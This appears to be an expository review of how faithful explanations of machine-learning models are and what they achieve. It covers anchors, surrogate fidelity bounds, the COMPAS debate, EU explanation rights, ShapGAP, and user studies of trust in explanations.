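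Anchors show why perfect fidelity matters. The rule "debt is at least 0.6 and savings are at most 0.67" explains one applicant's refusal by the original loan model, with a precision of about 99%. The bank could approve any 1,000 other applicants who satisfy the rule, and the precision could still be the same. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate box and approve everyone in those boxes, which can be so small that together they hold less than 1% of the applicants the rule covers. The tree can then approve just enough others to bring the precision down to the stated value. The same method works for any other pattern of decisions on the 1,000 applicants, so the rule doesn't exclude any pattern.

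The trick fails when the precision is 1, because even a tiny box has some probability, so a single approval inside the rule's region would push the precision below 1. A reader who knows that the rule is perfect can be sure that the bank refuses everyone the rule covers. A nearest counterfactual similarly guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Weaker counterfactuals don't guarantee this, and neither do the search heuristics that people use in practice.

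Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues prove that for the unrestricted classes, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. (For anchors, they prove this for rules that don't overlap.)

### Testing the theorem on a 99% rule

A 99% anchor still has value, because the theorem concerns only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and a pattern that remains possible can be extremely unlikely. If someone draws 100 applicants at random from those covered by a refusal rule with 99% precision, the most likely result is one approval or none. The chance of more than five approvals is roughly one in 2,000, and the chance that all 100 are approved is one in 10²⁰⁰. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave probabilistic arguments to future research.

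But the probabilities apply to random applicants, and the person reading the explanation may not be typical. For the loan model, the 99% rule makes all its mistakes in one corner, next to the decision boundary. It is wrong half the time for applicants whose savings and debt are both between 0.60 and 0.67, who also have the most reason to ask what would change the decision.

The theorem also allows a tree of unlimited depth, but every real tree has a definite depth. If the bank's tree has only one question, it can approve 1% of the people covered by the rule only by cutting a thin strip off one edge of the region. A reader who knows this can be certain that everyone well inside the region will be refused. With four questions, a tree can approve a small box almost anywhere in the region. The rule is still informative in the formal sense, since some patterns over many applicants remain impossible,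 but it no longer settles the decision for any particular neighbour. Günther and colleagues recommend giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. They consider informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but "by no means sufficient".

A perfect anchor can also be less useful than an imperfect one. Most people would learn more from a rule with a precision of 0.99 that covers a quarter of all applicants than from a rule with a precision of 1 that covers one applicant in a million. Sampling can't establish a precision of exactly 1, so the theorem applies only to a rule that someone has proved from the model's internals.

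So the theorem supports part of Rudin's argument. Someone who knows nothing about how complicated the model is can't be certain about other cases from an anchor that is even slightly imperfect. People who need less than certainty can often learn a good deal from one.

### Finding bugs and giving reasons

Developers looking for bugs don't need certainty. Suppose an explanation suggests that a model refuses applicants because their customer number ends in 7. A developer can change the last digit, resubmit the application and see whether the decision changes. If the explanation was wrong, the developer has wasted a few minutes. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data even when they are uninformative, and confine their warning to high-risk uses.

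A refused loan applicant, by contrast, may act on an explanation without being able to test it. Fleisher defends inaccurate explanations but makes an exception here. If a bank tells someone that it refused them because their income was too low, when something else drove the decision, it has failed to respect their right to an explanation.

What an applicant needs from an explanation also depends on what they plan to do. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a better one. For recourse, the explanation has to be right about the change it recommends. If the bank tells the applicant with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.6 to bring debt below 0.4, it can confirm the advice by running its model once on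 the new figures. A fidelity of 1.0 over all applicants would not make that advice more reliable.

Someone who contests a decision thinks it was mistaken, and here even perfect fidelity may not be enough. Imagine that LIME shows a bank's model favouring applicants who ask for larger loans. This is suspicious, and suggests that the model makes errors somewhere nearby, but it doesn't follow that the bank should have approved this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the same limitation applies to counterfactuals and anchors. They list three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards:

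- Other models with equally good support give the applicant a different decision.
- The bank had wrong information about the applicant, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The bank ignored further facts about the applicant that would have overruled the decision.

If the bank recorded a debt of 0.6 when the true figure was 0.3, the applicant needs to see the recorded data, not a better surrogate. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), few researchers have defined what it means for an explanation to enable someone to contest a decision, and contesting one successfully also depends on background conditions such as legal protections.

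### What EU law requires

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the relevant European rules fit together. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and the right to contest them. Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a non-binding recital. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

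In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK a score indicating very good credit standing and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, this information contradicted the actual assessment, so the explanation was wrong about the case it was supposed to explain.

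An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving CK the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that she could check the information. The list resembles the pooled data of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor.

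The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The firm also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had communicated. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. But neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough by itself, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

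The judgment doesn't mention fidelity scores, but it fits poorly with the idea that an explanation must match the model completely. The Court considered the formula inadequate, even though it would match the model for every possible customer. A short counterfactual covers far less but might be acceptable if it is true of the system the firm actually used. A surrogate that reached the right decision by a different procedure would be hard to defend under this standard, even if its fidelity were very high.

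The Court's answer doesn't give applicants a general right to verify the explanation themselves. But the authority or court that weighs a trade secret claim sees the protected information, so unlike an applicant who has only a letter, it could compare the explanation with the system.

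## What a score of 1.0 leaves open

Suppose an authority compares a firm's explanation with the firm's system on 1,000 customers, and the two agree every time. The fidelity score is 1.0, but it covers only those 1,000 customers, and the explanation may still be wrong about other customers.

### Disagreements that a sample can miss

Let p be the share of all inputs on which f and g disagree. A random input reveals no disagreement with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains possible solves

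(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.3%, so if a bank makes a million decisions, the explanation could get up to 3,000 of them wrong. To lower the limit to one in a million, the authority would have to test three million inputs.

The true error rate may be zero, but surrogates with known faults can also pass such tests. The 500-leaf staircase for the loan model is wrong about one applicant in 1,000, yet it has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making no mistakes on a test of 1,000 random applicants. All its errors are on applicants whose savings and debt differ by less than 0.002, and it misclassifies a quarter of that group.

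The limit is much looser for any small group, because only the test inputs from that group count.

| Applicants | Expected number in a test of 1,000 | Highest disagreement rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Savings and debt differ by less than 0.1 | 190 | 1.6% |
| A group that makes up 1% of applicants | 10 | 26% |

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test inputs to fit or choose the surrogate. Suppose a researcher fits 20 surrogates, each with a disagreement rate of 0.3%, and reports the best one. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 64%.

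### Near-perfect scores for intrusion detection

Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene reported scores close to 1.0 in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (2025). They trained four classifiers to recognise attacks in network traffic records, then explained individual classifications with LIME. In some versions they replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree or a random forest. They also varied the distribution LIME uses to generate invented records. They used 5,000 invented records for each explanation and repeated each explanation 30 times.

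| Surrogate | Reported R² |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | about 1.000 for all four classifiers with Beta, Gamma or Gaussian sampling |
| Random forest | often above 0.90, but about 0.85 for two classifiers with Gaussian sampling |
| Linear | sometimes below 0.20, with a low of 0.047 |

A linear surrogate with an R² of 0.047 predicts hardly better than a constant, so it is a poor explanation of these classifiers. It's harder to tell how good the trees are. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene define R² over the invented records around the explained case, and they describe no separate records for testing. A tree of unlimited size could give each of 5,000 records its own leaf, and its R² on those records would then be 1 even if the classifier's outputs were random numbers.

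I suspect something like this happened because the random forests scored worse than the single tree, whereas a forest usually predicts better on new data. Each tree in a forest normally trains on a resample that contains about 63% of the records. If the outputs were pure noise, about 63% of the trees would reproduce any given record's output, and the rest would predict roughly the average. The forest's error would be about 37% of the record's distance from the average, which gives an R² of about 1 − 0.37², or 0.86. So if the scores come from the records used for fitting, a forest could get 0.85 without learning anything about the classifier.

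The study also explained only three traffic records, one from each of three classes. The 30 repetitions reduce the noise from sampling around those records, but they add no new records. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene suggest testing more classes.

Even when the tree surrogate's R² was about 1.000, its explanations could change from run to run. For one classifier with Gaussian sampling, the lists of the ten most important features had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.71, which means two lists typically shared about eight of their ten features.

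### The same outputs from different features

Rudin warns that an explanation can perform almost identically to a model while using completely different features. This can happen when features are correlated in the data. Suppose a bank records whether applicants have a permanent job and whether they have a salary account. Among its 10,000 past applicants, everyone with a permanent job has a salary account, and nobody else does. The model f uses only the job, and the surrogate g uses only the account.

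| Permanent job | Salary account | Past applicants | Model f | Surrogate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5,000 | approve | approve |
| no | no | 5,000 | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | 0 | refuse | approve |
| yes | no | 0 | approve | refuse |

The fidelity of g on past applicants is 1.0. Then another firm starts offering salary accounts to freelancers. If freelancers with these accounts make up 10% of new applicants, fidelity falls to 0.90 because g mispredicts f's decision on every one of them, even though neither f nor g has changed. The 3/n rule would have put the disagreement rate below 0.03%, but it holds only while new applicants come from the same distribution as the test data.

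The explanation could mislead people even before then. A refused applicant who read g might open a salary account, reapply and be refused again.

An outsider who can query f would discover the difference by submitting an applicant with an account but no permanent job. Before the freelancers arrived, such an applicant would have counted as unrealistic. Realistic test inputs usually make a fidelity score more relevant, but a test limited to them would have missed this difference.

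If g matched f on all four rows, it would have to use the job, because f's answer depends only on the job. More generally, two functions that agree on every possible input depend on the same features. Rudin's warning therefore applies to scores measured on only some of the possible inputs, as almost all scores are.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica tested the score for racial bias, using data from Broward County, Florida. One test was a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that used race, sex, age, prior offences, the type of charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years to predict whether COMPAS rated them as low risk or higher risk.

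The regression estimates an 18% chance of a higher rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, and a 26% chance for a Black man with the same record. ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher rating, other things being equal, comes from this comparison.

According to Rudin, ProPublica built an explanation model that depended on race and wrongly concluded that COMPAS did too. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that used only age and criminal history could look from the outside like one that used race.

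Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) give the evidence for this view in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. These scores fell by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, 0.033 up to 50, and 0.021 after that. They then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict what remained, with and without race. A random forest had a typical error of 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

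That conclusion is tentative. Rudin and colleagues had no data on 12 questions about work and education or 10 about substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the paper's hypotheses. Including race also reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 3%. Race may have been a proxy for the missing answers, or COMPAS may depend on it slightly.

Several details of Rudin's account are open to question:

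- **Whether the regression was an explanation.** ProPublica used it to test for a disparity while holding other factors constant. It did not offer the regression as a substitute for COMPAS or report a fidelity score, so the case illustrates the problem of correlated features better than the problem of perfect scores.
- **Whether it was linear in age.** An earlier version of the critique, by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), said so. In fact ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups, and the 2020 version corrects this. The objection still has force, because the regression treats everyone under 25 alike. If Black defendants in that group were younger on average, the effect of their age would show up as an effect of race.
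- **What the criminologists objected to.** Rudin suggests that unfaithfulness was possibly the main flaw they found. But Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, list five objections, and none is that the regression relied on features COMPAS does not use. The closest is that a racial difference in average scores doesn't prove that a test is biased.

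Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, also rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, citing misspecified regression models among ProPublica's errors. Yet the company's own guide gave a formula linear in age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the company later called this description informal and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They take this as a sign that the real formula may be nonlinear, as they had conjectured.

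Another of ProPublica's findings comes directly from the ratings and outcomes, not from the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues dispute what these figures mean, since a model based only on age would be just as unfair by this measure.

Examining every model that fits the data nearly equally well can show which conclusions the data support. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures a model's reliance on a feature by swapping that feature's values between people and dividing the model's error after the swap by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The method then estimates the lowest and highest ratios among all well-fitting models of a given type. If the range for race includes 1, a good fit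 to COMPAS scores cannot establish that COMPAS uses race.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) found good models that ignore race, using data on 7,214 Broward County defendants. Those models predicted reoffending, not COMPAS scores, so they suggest that a risk score doesn't need race but are weak evidence about what COMPAS itself does.

### Comparing reasons with ShapGAP

An explanation has same-reasons faithfulness if it uses the same features and steps as the model. Researchers usually test this by explaining both f and g with the same method and comparing the results. *Unifying VXAI* calls this internal faithfulness and describes a simple version that counts how many of the most important features f and g share.

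Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, propose a measure called ShapGAP, which compares SHAP attributions:

ShapGAP = average over inputs of distance(SHAP values of f, SHAP values of g).

A ShapGAP of 0 is perfect. ShapGAP can use either the straight-line distance (L2) or the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity and ignores the size of the attributions. The timid surrogate for the loan model gives savings and debt exactly half the attributions that the model does, so its cosine ShapGAP is 0, while its L2 ShapGAP over the whole square is 0.096.

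Mariotti and colleagues tested ShapGAP on 569 breast cancer cases and 1,000 German credit records. They fitted logistic regression and small decision trees as surrogates to a black box's predictions, then scored them on held-out cases. On both datasets, logistic regression matched the black box's decisions more often than the trees did, but it had a much larger ShapGAP. Someone choosing between these surrogates by label fidelity would therefore pick the one with the worse ShapGAP.

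Part of that difference may come from the units. The usual shortcut for computing SHAP values from a logistic regression's coefficients gives log-odds, whereas a forest's SHAP values are normally in probabilities. A prediction of 0.9 is 0.4 above an even chance in probability but 2.2 above it in log-odds. Unless the researchers put both sets of values in the same units, the L2 distance would exaggerate the regression's gap. The black box for the credit data was also a random forest, which may favour tree surrogates.

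A more basic objection is that ShapGAP relies on attributions that themselves need validation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) reports that for some models even exactly computed SHAP scores mislead about which features have more influence. A surrogate could then get a good ShapGAP by reproducing a misleading attribution. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP only approximates a model's reasoning and leaves out interactions between features, but consider the approximation good enough to be useful.

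The example of the job and the salary account shows how much can depend on the attribution method. When only the account is known, SHAP needs some way to fill in a value for the job.

| How SHAP fills in the missing feature | Attributions for f (job, account) | Attributions for g (job, account) | L2 ShapGAP | Cosine ShapGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all applicants | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
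| From applicants with the same value of the known feature | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions are for an approved applicant, and the signs are reversed for a refused one. ShapGAP detects that f and g use different features when the attributions come from the first method. The second method splits the credit between both features because knowing the account reveals the job, so ShapGAP misses the difference completely.

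Comparing slopes can give yet another answer. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) notes that the explanations of a model and its surrogate can differ arbitrarily far. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 · s) to the bank's formula never changes the probability by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope for savings from 0.5 to about 1,000. The SHAP values would change by at most 0.002, so the ripple would hardly affect ShapGAP, while the difference in slopes would be very large.

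When SHAP values come from a model's outputs alone, ShapGAP also can't distinguish two models that always reach the same answer by different steps. For example, a random forest and its born-again tree have a ShapGAP of 0 on their decisions, although only the forest counts votes. Checking whether the steps match requires looking inside the models.

### A faithful explanation of a faulty model

An explanation that matched COMPAS perfectly, in both its ratings and its reasons, would repeat all of COMPAS's errors. In ProPublica's data on 7,214 defendants, COMPAS made 2,498 errors, giving a medium or high rating to 1,282 people who did not reoffend and a low rating to 1,216 who did.

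A high fidelity score therefore doesn't show that a model makes good decisions. A bank that approved every applicant whose surname began with a letter from A to M could explain this arbitrary policy in one line, with a fidelity of 1.0.

The explanation copies the model's errors, which helps someone looking for faults. Suppose the loan model's software stores a blank debt field as 0, so the model approves anyone with some savings who leaves the field blank. If 4% of applicants do this, two surrogates might look as follows.

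| Surrogate | Fidelity | Accuracy compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if savings exceed debt, or if debt is blank | 1.00 | the same |
| Approve if savings exceed debt, treating a blank as the average debt of 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 point higher |

The second surrogate refuses half of the applicants with a blank field, or 2% of the total. Its accuracy is higher because the example assumes that three-quarters of those people would not repay. An auditor who read it would see a sensible rule that predicts repayment better than the model does. They would not learn that applicants can get a loan by leaving a field blank, a fault they would see immediately in the first surrogate.

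A faithful explanation can also help someone show that an error in their data mattered. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't show that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. With a perfectly faithful explanation, he could have calculated his score with the wrong entry and with the right one.

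The reader still has to recognise a fault on seeing it. In their reply to critics, Rudin and colleagues give a rule for predicting arrest that is short enough to be its own explanation. It predicts arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend the rule, but they point out that people can criticise it because what it computes is visible. A defence lawyer could object straight away that it predicts the arrest of every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence.

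## Whether people's trust follows fidelity

If people's trust in an explanation is warranted, it should drop when fidelity drops. Only a few experiments have varied fidelity to test this. More trust isn't always a better result in such experiments. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, distinguishes maximising trust from calibrating it, which means getting people to trust a system when it deserves trust and distrust it when it doesn't.

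### An experiment with offensive tweets

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to act as a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets, and kept 286 after discarding incomplete and inattentive responses. Each participant first labelled 15 tweets alone. They then labelled the same 15 tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's prediction beside each. Finally, they filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

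The experiment had nine versions, which combined three classifiers with three highlighting conditions, and each participant saw only one. The classifiers labeled 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels, so it called almost every offensive tweet harmless and vice versa. Tweets averaged 14 to 15 words. Faithful explanations highlighted the four words that had most influenced the classifier, unfaithful explanations highlighted four random words, and the remaining versions had no highlighting.

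Papenmeier and colleagues measured fidelity by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words, as in one half of a removal test, and counting how often its label stayed the same. Participants saw the highlighted words but not these scores. The last column below gives the share of opportunities in which people changed a correct label to match the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Fidelity | Self-reported trust | Followed a wrong prediction |
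|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | faithful | 0.98 | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 0.74 | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | none | – | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | faithful | 1.00 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | random | 0.77 | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | none | – | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | faithful | 0.97 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 0.72 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | none | – | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on self-reported trust. People trusted the best classifier most and the worst one least, whatever explanation they saw. Fidelity made a difference only for the middle classifier, where random words lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2 and faithful words left it unchanged. For the best classifier, both kinds of explanation lowered trust from 3.0 to 2.7. This drop is less certain than the middle classifier's, because with about 32 people per version it is only about two and a half standard errors.

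People trusted the middle classifier no more with faithful explanations than with none, even though those explanations had a measured fidelity of exactly 1.00. That score was easy to get because the classifier gave every word a weight of +1 or −1, so a single word that counted towards the decision would normally reproduce it. Fidelity was still 1.00 when Papenmeier and colleagues kept only one word per tweet. The highlighting could therefore get a perfect score without showing how the other words balanced out.

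Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of the versions. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), which appears to use the same questionnaire, reports that trust did rise among 213 people, whether the explanation was a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language. The task was different, and each group rated the system both with and without an explanation, so participants could compare the two, which nobody in the tweet experiment could do.

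### What people said and what they did

With the best classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust but followed its wrong predictions least often. People who saw faithful words followed wrong predictions six times as often as those who saw no explanation. They were also slightly more likely to accept a correct prediction after making a mistake of their own (32% of the time, compared with 26% without an explanation). So the explanations mostly made people more likely to follow the classifier, rather than better at telling when it was right.

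These percentages come from very few decisions. The best classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so 36% represents at most a dozen people and 6% about two. The difference was statistically significant, but Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and say the measure needs validating.

They suggest that people may fill in a questionnaire attentively but label tweets without much thought. They compare this with a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people agreed to a small request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. When the request was larger, only a real reason helped. The tweet experiment doesn't quite fit this pattern, since people followed the best classifier's mistakes about twice as often with faithful words as with random ones.

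Participants also rated how predictable the classifiers were. The best classifier scored about 3 out of 5 and the worst about 2, even though the worst nearly always gave the opposite label to the best and was just as easy to predict. People seem to have confused being wrong with being unpredictable. This confusion is a problem for using ratings to measure trust in an explanation, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should make it more predictable without making it look better.

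### Fidelity or plausibility

Participants could judge accuracy by reading the tweets and deciding for themselves which were offensive, but they couldn't check fidelity because nobody showed them which words the classifier had really used. Random highlighting on words like "the" or "with" would have looked absurd as a reason for calling a tweet offensive. The people who lost trust in the middle classifier may therefore have done so because its explanations looked implausible, rather than because they were unfaithful. An experiment to separate the two causes would need explanations that sound sensible but misdescribe the model, which Papenmeier and colleagues leave to future research.

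*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) found in a study with experts in law and criminal justice that high-fidelity explanations can also raise people's trust in a flawed model.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues built on the tweet experiment in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, using a model that predicts how well pupils do at school. They edited LIME and SHAP explanations by hand so that some agreed with a separate measurement of which features mattered and others differed from it substantially. Their 30 participants trusted both kinds about equally, whether trust was measured by questionnaire or by behaviour.

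A sample of 30 could easily miss a real difference, and the statistical test appears to have treated each person's three results as if they came from three different people, which usually makes differences harder to detect. The behavioural measure was the share of appropriate decisions, so it may reflect how well people did the task more than how much they trusted the explanation. By that measure, participants did better with either kind of explanation than with none.

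### Whether people notice an incorrect explanation

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the study by Wang and colleagues among those in which poor explanations could harm trust, although that study's results don't show this. The paper's own experiment measures understanding instead of trust, but it varies correctness more finely and largely removes the problem of plausibility.

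The researchers showed 200 people meaningless curves so that nobody could rely on common sense. Each curve was a random wiggle of 200 points with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of its own, so participants needed a heat map to show them which one had been added. For one group, the heat map was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the added part. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

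| Correctness of the heat map | Predictions that matched the AI | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would match the AI half the time, so people with the two worst heat maps had learned almost nothing. The experiment doesn't show whether improving an explanation from 85% to a perfect 100% matters, because the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-point gap ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

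Even with the completely correct (100%) heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could say what the AI based its answers on. The heat map showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. Fewer than 35% of people in this group agreed that the explanations seemed complete.

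People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than chance. If trust depends on a feeling of understanding, many people will keep trusting an explanation after it stops being useful.

Ratings of the explanation were related to actual performance only in the 100% group, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. At lower levels, most were close to zero. With about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so this difference could be due to chance, and Baer and colleagues treat it as exploratory. If the difference is real, it might suggest that people can judge an explanation properly only when it is perfect.

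### Fluent explanations and wrong answers

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, and users rarely know how faithful those explanations are. Such explanations can make people more willing to follow a model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral written explanation, though the effect seemed to taper off for the most persuasive explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such effect in people's own reports. Participants reported almost the same confidence, about 5.7 to 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and similar reliance whether they saw either of two kinds of explanation or none.

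Calibration depends on whether an explanation helps people reject wrong answers in particular. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either a text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

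In the second experiment, 100 people each solved ten puzzles. Those who had help saw six correct AI answers and four wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that a participant replaced with the right one. People recovered from 16.2% of the errors when they saw a language model's explanation, and from 37.5% when they saw the AI's probability for each possible answer.

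This evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes is weaker than it looks. Each figure is based on only 20 people, and the differences between the four kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the format may not have caused the gap.

The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and produced a different ranking. Eighty people answered ten questions each, and the AI's answers were again correct on six and wrong on four.

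| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people given the language model's explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. Cohen and colleagues report that the differences in error recovery were highly significant (p < .001), but they give the same test statistic, 22.30, for recovery and for accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying error, more likely the one for recovery. A simple test that treats all 320 responses to wrong answers as independent gives a p of about .07 for recovery. The evidence for an advantage in overall accuracy looks much stronger.

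Cohen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference between the tasks. A written argument suits a question about arguments, but on a visual puzzle the reader has to translate it back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the law questions, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

Neither task required an explanation to be faithful to the model. A reader can spot a bad argument for answer C by checking it against the question, whether or not the model reached C that way. A refused loan applicant can't check an explanation this way, because the application doesn't show how the bank's model used it.

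People also differ in how well they can check an AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants how well they knew each problem. People who knew the answer could judge the AI's answer without an explanation. Those who were unsure whether they could solve the problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation.

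### Showing people a score

None of these experiments showed participants a fidelity score, and very few studies, if any, seem to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether people would trust an explanation more if they knew it had scored 1.0.

The closest evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tested confidence indicators on chatbot answers. Indicators of high confidence generally made people trust an answer slightly more before they learned whether it was correct. Trust fell sharply when an answer marked as confident turned out to be wrong, and changed less when an answer marked as uncertain turned out to be right.

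People interpret confidence scores differently. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean the answer has already been checked will probably check it less carefully than someone who takes it to mean an 85% chance of being correct. A fidelity score would be even easier to misread, since an applicant whose refusal was marked "fidelity 1.0" could easily conclude that the bank had made no mistake. To find out whether people's trust follows the real fidelity or the displayed score, researchers would have to vary the two separately.
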